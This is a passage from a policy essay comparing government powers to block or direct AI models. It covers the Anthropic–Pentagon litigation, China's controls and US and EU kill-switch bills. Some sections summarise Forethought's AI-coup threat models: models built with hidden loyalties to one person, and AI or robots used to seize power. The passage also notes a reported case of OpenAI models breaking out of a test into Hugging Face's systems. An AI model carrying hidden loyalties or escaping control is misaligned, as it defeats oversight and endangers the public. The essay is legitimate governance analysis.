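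Amodei replied that Anthropic understood that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He said the company had never objected to a particular operation but was refusing a narrow set of uses, some of them because today's technology could not support them safely and reliably.

Anthropic's argument seems strongest on autonomous weapons. The company trained Claude and knows a lot about how it fails, so its warning deserves the attention a pilot gives to an aircraft maker's speed limit. The Pentagon can run its own tests and may learn things about combat that Anthropic does not know, but the law cannot settle whether a model works.

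The disagreement over surveillance is mainly about what the law should allow, and elected officials have a better claim to decide that than a company does. But the limit protects citizens from the same government that wants to remove it, and much of the relevant activity is secret. Congress could settle the matter by writing new rules for surveillance with AI, which would leave less for Hegseth or Amodei to decide.

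Even if the Pentagon completely won this argument, that would justify only buying from another supplier, not stopping a company that makes fighter jet parts from using Claude in its payroll department.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk twice, under different laws. The company therefore sued in two courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

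In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that:

- officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated its right to free speech
- they had given the company no chance to respond before acting
- the law they used concerns sabotage by an adversary, and does not let the defense secretary stop contractors from doing unrelated business with a company
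- the decision was arbitrary, because Hegseth announced the result before his staff wrote the justification, and nobody recorded which milder measures they had considered.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

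The case in Washington concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April the federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during an active conflict, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

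The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing military tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth's decision (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

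The judges disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The law in the California case defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person". The judges also disagreed about motive. Lin thought officials were retaliating for public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms. The title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reflects the D.C. Circuit's view.

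The technical evidence favours Anthropic on one point and is less clear on another. Michael first said that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change it during an operation. The government stopped relying on this claim after Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The government still feared that Anthropic might hide changes in a future version. This fear is not absurd, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before use, but tests can miss behaviour that a developer has hidden. The same fear would apply to any developer, though, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than other AI models, so only the government's distrust of Anthropic set the company apart.

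Together, the rulings let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their defence work. If Lin's decision survives an appeal, the government cannot make those contractors cut all ties with the company.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main argument, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, is that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of their reading when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer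 know what might make them a risk.

The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A refusal to buy Claude uses only the power to block, and it could be a safety measure if the Pentagon had good evidence of tampering. The Pentagon instead threatened exclusion to get Anthropic to allow two more uses. If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, officials can treat a supplier's refusal of a contract term as evidence that it is untrustworthy, and then exclude it from defence work. Anthropic was still able to refuse, but a smaller company that depended on military contractors for most of its income might not have survived long enough to get a ruling.

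### Buying politically neutral AI

The federal government also tries to influence AI models through its buying conditions. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires that any large language model an agency buys, the kind of AI behind chatbots, follow two principles. The model should be truthful when users ask for facts, and it should be a neutral tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The order's examples of such bias include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures of them.

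Accuracy matters for safety when officials rely on a model's answers, and any buyer may insist on it. The second principle has much less to do with safety. It requires someone to decide which opinions are ideological, and the order already names one set of them.

A developer can refuse by not selling to the government. It can also comply without retraining its model, since the order lets companies satisfy part of the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give a model. The order tells officials to avoid being too prescriptive and allows exceptions for national security systems. The main penalty is that a company must pay the cost of removing its model if an agency ends the contract because the model breaks the rules, after giving the company time to fix it.

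The order states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, but its conditions for federal purchases could still affect the models other customers get. Suppose a developer would earn $50 million from federal sales and could meet the conditions either by building a separate government version for $20 million or by changing its main model for $5 million. The cheaper way to keep the federal business is to change the model for all customers. The government's purchasing conditions would then have influenced a product used by millions of people.

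This is milder direction than the treatment of Anthropic. A company that rejects the terms loses only the government's business, unless officials add other threats.

### Blocking and steering in China

China's government uses both powers on the same companies. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public an AI service that could influence public opinion. This mainly gives the government power to block services. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they would not cover an accident during training or in-house use.

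The assessment mixes safety with censorship. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, including discrimination, privacy violations and content that conflicts with "core socialist values". Developers have to test their models on a bank of questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer. The second limit is sensible because it stops a model from passing by refusing nearly everything. But the test also counts criticism of the Communist Party as a danger, so it protects the government as well as the public.

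Beijing steers developers mainly through their supply of chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for China. Two months later Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only domestic AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. Officials also held up imports of the more powerful H200 in 2026. Officials often give such instructions privately, which makes it hard to tell an order from strong advice.

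Officials did give a security reason. In July 2025 the regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden ways to track them or switch them off, which Nvidia denied. A country that depends on a rival's chips has grounds to worry about this. But the instructions also help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers find customers, and they don't make Chinese models less likely to help someone build a weapon. Weaker chips may slow the development of dangerous models, but officials are trying to build an industry that can develop models faster.

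The experience of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, suggests that a company can resist official pressure to use domestic chips when they don't work well enough. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. After repeated technical problems, the company went back to Nvidia's chips for training but kept trying to use Huawei's to run the finished model.

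DeepSeek had a technical excuse, and a Chinese developer would probably find it harder to refuse on principle. Anthropic could publish its reasons, sue the defense secretary and keep selling to private customers while it waited for a ruling. A Chinese company that openly defied the government would still need official permission for its next public service, and it could not count on an independent court to protect it.

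## Which power is easier to abuse?

Directive power can do more damage in the wrong hands, because anyone who wants to seize control of a country with AI needs systems that obey them, and blocking other people's models does not provide any. Veto power is probably easier to abuse in everyday ways, because an official who holds up a critic's model can give the same security reasons an honest official would. Veto power becomes more dangerous when the overseer can block some developers and not others, or has AI systems of its own.

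### Why a coup takes more than a veto

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. Until now, even dictators have needed soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders, and some will refuse. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, but only when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove much of this check.

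Suppose a plot needs 20 people, and each has a 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 12%. If AI systems do the work of all but three of them, that chance rises to 73%.

Forethought describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- Leaders could get AI systems that openly put their orders first. An army in a hurry might deploy robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict.
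- A system could have a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve an institution but works for somebody else. An executive could have a company's AI researchers build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then pass it on to later ones, including those that an army buys.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or political strategy.

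All of these routes depend on AI much more advanced than the models of April 2025, when Forethought published its analysis. The argument rests on plausible scenarios, since nobody has yet attempted such a coup. But each route requires somebody to decide how a model behaves or who gets it. An overseer that can only block models decides neither, so it would have no AI that obeys it, however many models it refused.

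State-run development would give officials both veto and directive power, but they might lose them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the US government merges frontier AI development into a single project in 2030 and gives its director very broad authority. He replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, which build a hidden loyalty to him into all later models. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director uses the army's robots to take over.

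A single project is especially risky because no outsider would know enough to check its models, and the government and the army would both depend on one supplier. Forethought accepts that centralising development could reduce racing between companies and protect models from theft, but it would still avoid centralising unless other dangers made it necessary. It recommends contracts that let companies and governments veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments. Anthropic claimed a veto of this kind over two military uses of Claude.

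### How a blocker can put an ally in front

A veto can still change who has the best AI. Suppose three developers have new models with capabilities of 100, 90 and 60, and each goes back to an older model at 50 if the overseer refuses the new one. If the overseer's ally is the developer at 60, the overseer can put it in the lead by refusing the other two models.

| New models blocked | Models in use | Who leads | Lead over the next best |
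|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 90, 60 | Strongest developer | 10 |
| 100 and 90 | 60, 50, 50 | The ally | 10 |
| 90 and 60 | 100, 50, 50 | Strongest developer | 50 |
| All three | 50, 50, 50 | Nobody | 0 |

Blocking the two better models moves the overseer's ally from 40 points behind the leader to 10 points ahead of everyone else, without improving the ally's model. That lead is enough to win customers, who will usually buy the best model they can get. It may also be enough for an attacker if the defenders have to rely on weaker models. The lead would not help with a task that no model scoring 60 can do, such as designing a new kind of weapon.

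An overseer can do more harm if its ally is already the strongest developer. Blocking the other two developers increases the leader's advantage from 10 points to 50, and the public may hardly notice because the best model stays on sale. Forethought warns that a leading developer could lobby for restrictions on its competitors, and that national security might be a plausible reason for them, particularly in wartime.

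The length and scope of the block matter too. If it stops the two better developers from training as well as releasing models, and the ally improves by 5 points a month, the ally will reach 100 in eight months. Its model will then be as good as the best one the overseer blocked, though nobody ordered the ally to build it. If the block covers only releases, the two rivals can keep improving their models in-house and will probably be ahead again as soon as the overseer lifts it.

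The overseer also needs an ally willing to return the favour. A veto can make a developer rich, but the overseer cannot use it to order that developer to build a model with a hidden loyalty. The overseer would have to ask, and a company that owes its lead to the overseer's vetoes might find it hard to say no. Foreign competition also limits the scheme, because the ally loses its lead if customers can buy a foreign model at 80.

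### When the overseer has models of its own

Suppose the government owns an AI model, and the same officials decide whether companies may release better ones. Each refusal would protect the government's model from competition. Even honest officials would have a reason to see danger in a competitor's model, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a refusal came from caution or self-interest.

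Testing creates a less obvious problem, because an overseer needs access to a model to examine it before release. If officials could keep using the model at 100 for their own purposes while refusing its release to everyone else, they would have exclusive access to the best AI in the country without having built or ordered it. This is the main exception to the argument that an overseer gains no models by refusing them. Strictly, it goes beyond blocking, because the officials would have chosen themselves as the only recipient.

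A developer can reduce this risk by running the model on its own computers, recording what the testers do and ending their access after the test. But the developer may not be able to insist on these terms. Forethought expects that heads of state and military leaders could demand unrestricted access on national security grounds. It recommends giving several independent bodies access to capabilities that are too dangerous to publish, because sole access by one actor creates the greatest danger of a coup.

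### Retaliation, pressure on speech and favours

Critics of the 2026 reviews, who come from both sides of American politics, worry more about ordinary political abuses than about coups. The left-leaning Center for American Progress (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026) and Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute (*The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, 2026), both think the government has created a licensing system in all but name. They fear that officials will use it to punish enemies, help friends and control what models say. Some of this has happened, though mostly without a veto over releases.

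The best evidence of retaliation comes from the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, though two courts disagreed about whether it was retaliatory. Judge Rita Lin found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In the passage that Reason quotes, the D.C. Circuit majority concluded from the timeline that Anthropic's advocacy did not cause the blacklisting. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons.

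This timeline is good evidence that criticism alone did not provoke the Pentagon. It is less useful for explaining why officials went so far beyond ending the contract. The dissenting judge did not decide the question of free speech.

Nobody has shown that the June ban on Fable and Mythos was retaliation. The Center for American Progress points to the hostility between Anthropic and the administration, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Londoño concludes from the ban that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The ban is weak evidence for this, because agencies were still designing the voluntary review when the Commerce Department sent its letter, and by Anthropic's account the government had tested Fable before its launch.

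China is the clearest case of officials using refusals to control speech. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how the country's registration system began as a light requirement that applied after a service launched. Over time, regulators started withholding approval until a model's answers fitted the official ideology.

Loesel fears that the United States could follow China. A government that now asks a developer to show that its model won't help build a cyber weapon could later ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. This is possible, but China's government censored the press and the internet long before it registered any algorithms, so what happened there may be due more to that government than to registration.

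American courts would be a stronger obstacle. They are very suspicious of prior restraint, the requirement to get official permission before expressing something. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that restricting the open release of a model, or access to it through a developer's servers, would be a prior restraint. They also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, so the outcome of a case could depend on what the government had blocked. Legal protection can also be slow. Former national security officials must submit their books for review before publication, and the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) notes that this much narrower system has led to years of disputes over delays and restrictions on legitimate speech.

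Officials can also put pressure on speech without any power over releases. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025) discusses an attempt to influence how chatbots answer questions about the president. It cites *NRA v. Vullo*, in which a gun rights group accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the group in 2024. The regulator had authority over the insurers but not over what the group said. An AI company would be in a position similar to the insurers' if the officials who disliked its chatbot's answers also decided when it could release its next model.

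The evidence for favours is the thinnest. The Center for American Progress offers two hypothetical cases. In one, officials make the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election but exclude the Democratic National Committee. In the other, the president holds back one company's model but allows the release of a model from a competitor in which he or his family has invested.

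Only the second case can be done with a veto alone, and it works like the example with three developers. Giving one party early access means choosing recipients, which goes beyond a veto. How much that party gained would depend on how much better the new model was than the one its opponents had. A month with a slightly better writing assistant would be very unlikely to decide an election, but Forethought thinks that exclusive access to superhuman political strategy could, and recommends sharing such abilities with all parties.

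There is no evidence that either favour has happened. But users were selected for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, and much about the review process is secret. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit, filed on 1 September, to obtain the review framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. As long as the names stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have played favourites.

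Officials could also do a friend a favour by approving the friend's dangerous model. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* argues that certifying a model as safe gives at most a false sense of security, because even developers cannot predict all of its failures. The problem would be worse if officials had not really examined the model.

### Is an informal veto worse than a formal one?

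Londoño opposes an approval agency for AI modelled on the FDA, but thinks the White House's informal approach may be even worse. Congress would define the powers of any agency it set up, and the agency would have to publish its reasons, let companies and scientists criticise them, and allow appeals. The June ban had none of these protections, and the public learned about the alleged jailbreak from the media. As written, the review in the executive order was "conspicuously hands-off", as Lawfare put it, so a company could not have learned from the order what officials might do to it.

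Londoño is right that a formal process makes abuse easier to detect. The judge in the emergency contraception case could show that politics had affected the FDA's decision only because the agency had left years of documents. But Londoño goes too far in claiming that such a process guarantees due process, as the long fight over those pills shows.

A formal veto also lasts longer than informal threats. Threats work only if a company believes them, and the next president can stop making them without asking Congress. A law would give the veto to every later administration, including ones its supporters would never have trusted with it. Loesel makes this point about any regulatory choke point, however well intentioned.

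### Is losing some good models a fair price?

Even an honest overseer will sometimes block a good model. Alexander Hamilton addressed the same objection to the American president's veto in *The Federalist 73*, published in March 1788. He admitted that a power to prevent bad laws includes a power to prevent good ones, but argued that the loss of a few good laws would be "amply compensated by the advantage of preventing a number of bad ones".

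Hamilton thought a veto would be useful even if the president were no wiser than Congress, because people in different positions were unlikely to make the same mistake, or to have the same bad motive, at the same moment. This reasoning applies well to AI, where a regulator can know less than a developer's engineers and still catch a danger that they overlooked in their hurry to release a model.

Hamilton's other main reason applies less well to AI. He thought that American legislatures changed the law too often, so anything that kept it stable would probably do more good than harm. A veto usually leaves people under laws they know, but if an overseer delays a model, some people may die of diseases that it would have helped doctors treat. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) makes this complaint, comparing AI approval to the FDA's delays of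 promising medicines.

Suppose nine out of ten new models are safe, and each safe one would save 100 lives a month. The tenth would kill 10,000 people, but a review would catch it. If reviewing all ten delays them by a month, 900 people die because of the delay, and the review is clearly worth it. If it delays them by a year, 10,800 people die, which is more than the review saves. Fewer people would die because of the delay if older models could do most of the same medical work.

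So Hamilton's answer can hold for AI if reviews are short and the danger is large. The Center for Data Innovation warns that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, but the review in the June 2026 order lasted at most 30 days. The calculation also assumes an honest overseer. If officials delay the nine safe models and let an ally release the dangerous one, the public loses 900 lives a month to the delay and another 10,000 to the ally's model.

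Hamilton expected presidents to use the veto too seldom rather than too often, because Congress had more weight. Even a British king, he wrote, would hesitate to reject a bill that both houses had passed, and would use his influence to stop it before it reached him. An AI regulator dealing with a single company has less reason to hesitate, as the Commerce Department showed when it took two leading models off the market in an afternoon. Like the king, it can also apply pressure before there is anything to refuse.

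Hamilton was defending a veto that two-thirds of each house could override. The June ban had no such override, and Anthropic got it lifted by negotiating with the department that had imposed it. In the same essay, Hamilton explains that Congress may not change a president's pay during his term because "a power over a man's support is a power over his will". An overseer that decides whether a company can sell new products has much the same power over the company.

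### What if only the companies can say no?

Without a public veto, company executives would direct AI development with few outside limits. In Forethought's view, leaders within AI projects pose the greatest risk of hidden loyalties, especially if they have replaced their employees with obedient AI. An executive might demand a model without safeguards, arguing that it would make their work more productive. When Forethought published its analysis, companies did not have to publicly disclose what their internal models could do.

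| | Company executives | Officials who can only block | Officials who can direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could they get a model that is loyal to them? | Yes, by changing how the company trains it | Only if a developer agrees | Yes, by ordering one |
| Could they keep the best model to themselves? | Yes, by not releasing it | Only if they keep access to a model under review | Yes, by choosing who receives it |
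| Could they hold back a competitor's model? | Only by lobbying or sabotage | Yes | Yes, by giving its computing power to others |

Officials have other means of doing harm, since governments command armies and can prosecute people who resist them. But officials also face elections and can lose in court, though the Anthropic cases show how slow and uncertain litigation can be. Executives have to worry about competitors, boards, prosecutors and their own staff. Employees may be the most useful of these checks because they can see what happens inside the company, but they will matter less if AI takes over their work.

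A public power to block can limit executives without giving officials a model of their own. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's executives would try to misuse a powerful model, and a 10% chance that the officials overseeing them would allow it. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1%. This is Hamilton's argument about people in different positions. But executives and officials can trade favours. If dishonest executives could win over the officials half the time, the chance would rise to 5%, which is still lower than the 10% without a veto.

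The veto also has to cover what companies do with their models in-house. Encode quotes Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who argues that extra barriers to release would prolong the time when only the companies have the most advanced models. An overseer that could also block internal use would be a much better check on executives. But an overseer that favoured one company could also stop better developers from using their models in-house, which would turn that company's market lead into a lead in capability.

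## What rules could keep a power to block from growing?

Rules can keep a power to block from growing by limiting what the overseer can trade for favours. An official who may stop a model only for a published reason, and only until a fixed date, has little to offer a company in return. When the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's best models in June 2026, no American law set such limits for AI. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules on when or by what standard to use it.

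Members of Congress have since drafted several sets of rules, and the European Commission now has the power to withdraw models under an existing law. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. This is a little harsh on two House bills from July 2026, which name an official and define the danger, though the bills differ widely on these questions.

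### Bills in Congress and a law in Europe

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, days after the news that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

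Six members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the training, internal use or release of a frontier model. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat who led the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, has since revised it. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

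Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. In September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies could challenge a block in federal court, but that negotiators were still deciding how much power the government would get. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no text by 14 September, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Cruz said that the parties had not agreed and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

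A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further by permanently banning artificial superintelligence, temporarily pausing the development of advanced AI, and creating a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban leaves officials less to bargain with than a licence does, because they have no permission to grant. But someone would still have to decide which models count as superintelligent, and a company whose model fell just below the line would have good reason to please whoever decides.

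Two more proposals appeared at the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a release. None of these proposals had become law by 4 December.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask the provider of a general-purpose model to meet its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. These measures are formally requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

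| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may block | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | European Commission |
| On what finding | Imminent catastrophic risk | A listed incident has happened | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| For how long | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No limit | No limit |
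| Reasons | Written; published for final orders | Report to Congress | Written, to the company |
| Appeal inside the agency | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | Petition within 48 hours; silence after five days means no | Company normally heard beforehand |
| Court review | After a final order | From the start, if the company files within 60 days | EU courts |
| May it single out users? | Yes | Yes, accounts that pose a risk | The article does not mention users |

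The two House bills differ most in their conditions for blocking. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must find a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

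The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security issue an order only after an incident has occurred outside structured testing, so it requires no prediction. Some of the listed incidents are grave, such as unintended behaviour that kills ten people. But the list also includes any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum harm. Read literally, that could cover a shopping assistant that tries to keep customers chatting. Homeland Security could therefore treat a great deal of ordinary misbehaviour as an incident. The main protection is that its order must be proportionate to the incident.

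The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test. But the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the test ended when the models got out.

Article 93 is the loosest of the three. Its most demanding condition, a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, applies to orders to reduce a risk, while a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". European courts would also ask whether a recall was proportionate. If a company offers commitments that would reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This is conditional approval written into law, but the commitments must reduce the risk, so a promise to build a data centre in France would not qualify.

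### How each safeguard closes a route to directing

Seven safeguards make it harder to turn blocking into directing through conditions, selective refusals, delays or hints:

- Published criteria let a company check whether an official's hint has any basis. If its model clearly meets the standard, it can ignore the hint.
- Equal application stops the overseer from refusing one developer while approving an equally dangerous model from another. In the earlier example, each company lost $20 million if the overseer refused both and $50 million if it was the only one refused, so this rule takes away more than half of the pressure.
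- Deadlines limit what a delay can cost. A developer losing $5 million a week would give up as much as $50 million to escape a ten-week review, but no more than $10 million to escape one that must end in two.
- Written reasons oblige the overseer to connect each condition to a danger. An official who wants a share of the revenue has to write that down, which is embarrassing, or leave it out, in which case the company does not owe it.
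- Court review gives somebody outside the agency the job of comparing the reasons with the criteria.
- Expiry makes the overseer justify a block again. Under an open-ended order, an official can keep asking for one more concession.
- A ban on naming purposes or users removes the most direct route, because choosing either is already directing.

Most of these rules depend on the others. Judges can do little with written reasons unless they can compare them with a published standard. This is one problem with the secret review framework of August 2026. That month, five Democratic senators objected to the administration's opaque standards for judging a model's security risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

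The effect of a deadline likewise depends on what happens when officials miss it. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the secretary five days to answer a company's petition but counts silence as a refusal, so the secretary can reject a petition by ignoring it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order lapses if the secretary does not act in time. The MONITOR Act needs strong deadlines more than either House bill does, because a licence makes a developer wait until officials approve, as drug companies have had to since 1962.

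The FRONTIER Act also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. They therefore can't bring more developers under their control and then sell them exceptions, as the government was in a position to do when it began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chips. But they also can't lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The AI Kill Switch Act instead requires Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. This keeps the law current but lets the department decide how far its own power to block extends.

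One of the FRONTIER Act's rules could discourage the government from publishing criteria. A secretary who has published methods for assessing a risk must apply them in a technical assessment before making a full finding, but a secretary who has published none can skip this step. It would be better to require publication first and allow exceptions only for dangers that no published method covers.

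### Eighteen days without a judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The company should normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close to allow it. The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The secretary, or an officer the secretary chooses, has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide.

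To continue the block, the secretary must issue a final order with full written findings. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The bill does not limit the number of renewals.

Except on constitutional grounds, no court may review a provisional order until a final order replaces it. The June ban on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Under this bill, a similar ban could begin and end without a hearing or a judge. If the secretary lifted it after the company made promises, there would be no final order, so no court could decide whether the provisional order had been lawful under the Act. Provisional orders could therefore become the most useful tool for an official who wants a concession.

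The company would still be in a better position than Anthropic was. In the order, the secretary would have to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any possible repair. The secretary would have to lift the order once the company met those conditions and could not add new ones at will. Congress would get a copy within three days. But if the secretary ignored these duties, the company would need a court to enforce them and might have to wait more than a month for one. Letting a judge review a provisional order after a week would solve most of this problem. It would not slow the first response, because the order could stay in force during the review.

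The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies quicker access to a court, since they can challenge an order in the D.C. Circuit as soon as they receive it. But the judges have less basis for reviewing an order, because the bill doesn't require the secretary to send the company written reasons or say what would end the order, and it sets no expiry date.

### Who may still use the model?

A FRONTIER Act order can apply to particular people, "categories of persons", purposes or uses. This is useful when only a model's biology answers are dangerous, because an order can restrict those without affecting programmers. But the same wording would let the secretary choose a developer's customers by barring everyone else.

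Another clause in the bill provides a better tool, because it lets an order depend on facts such as whether specified safeguards are in place. An order could bar anyone from using the biology functions without an identity check, and any laboratory could qualify by introducing one. Legislators could limit officials to conditions of this kind, but let them cut off a named user when there is evidence that the user is dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act works roughly like that exception, since it lets Homeland Security have a company suspend specific accounts that pose a risk without restricting anyone else.

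The rules also need to cover the government's other powers, or officials will use those instead. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop any other action taken on those grounds.

This would improve on the law as it stood in June, but the clause applies only if officials act on those grounds. An official could avoid the hearing and the deadlines by sending another export letter that cited a serious but not imminent security concern. Claiming a lesser danger would therefore make the safeguards easier to escape. A broader clause could cover every order to stop a model for safety or security reasons, although the government would probably insist on keeping some export controls for sales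 to hostile states.

Equal application also has a gap, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A secretary could stop a company from using a model in-house but could not treat the army's lawful use of the same model as a catastrophic risk. An overseer that restricts everyone's AI except the government's is in the position Forethought warns about in its coup scenarios, though there are arguments for letting the military decide about its own systems.

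### Chips that all run or all stop

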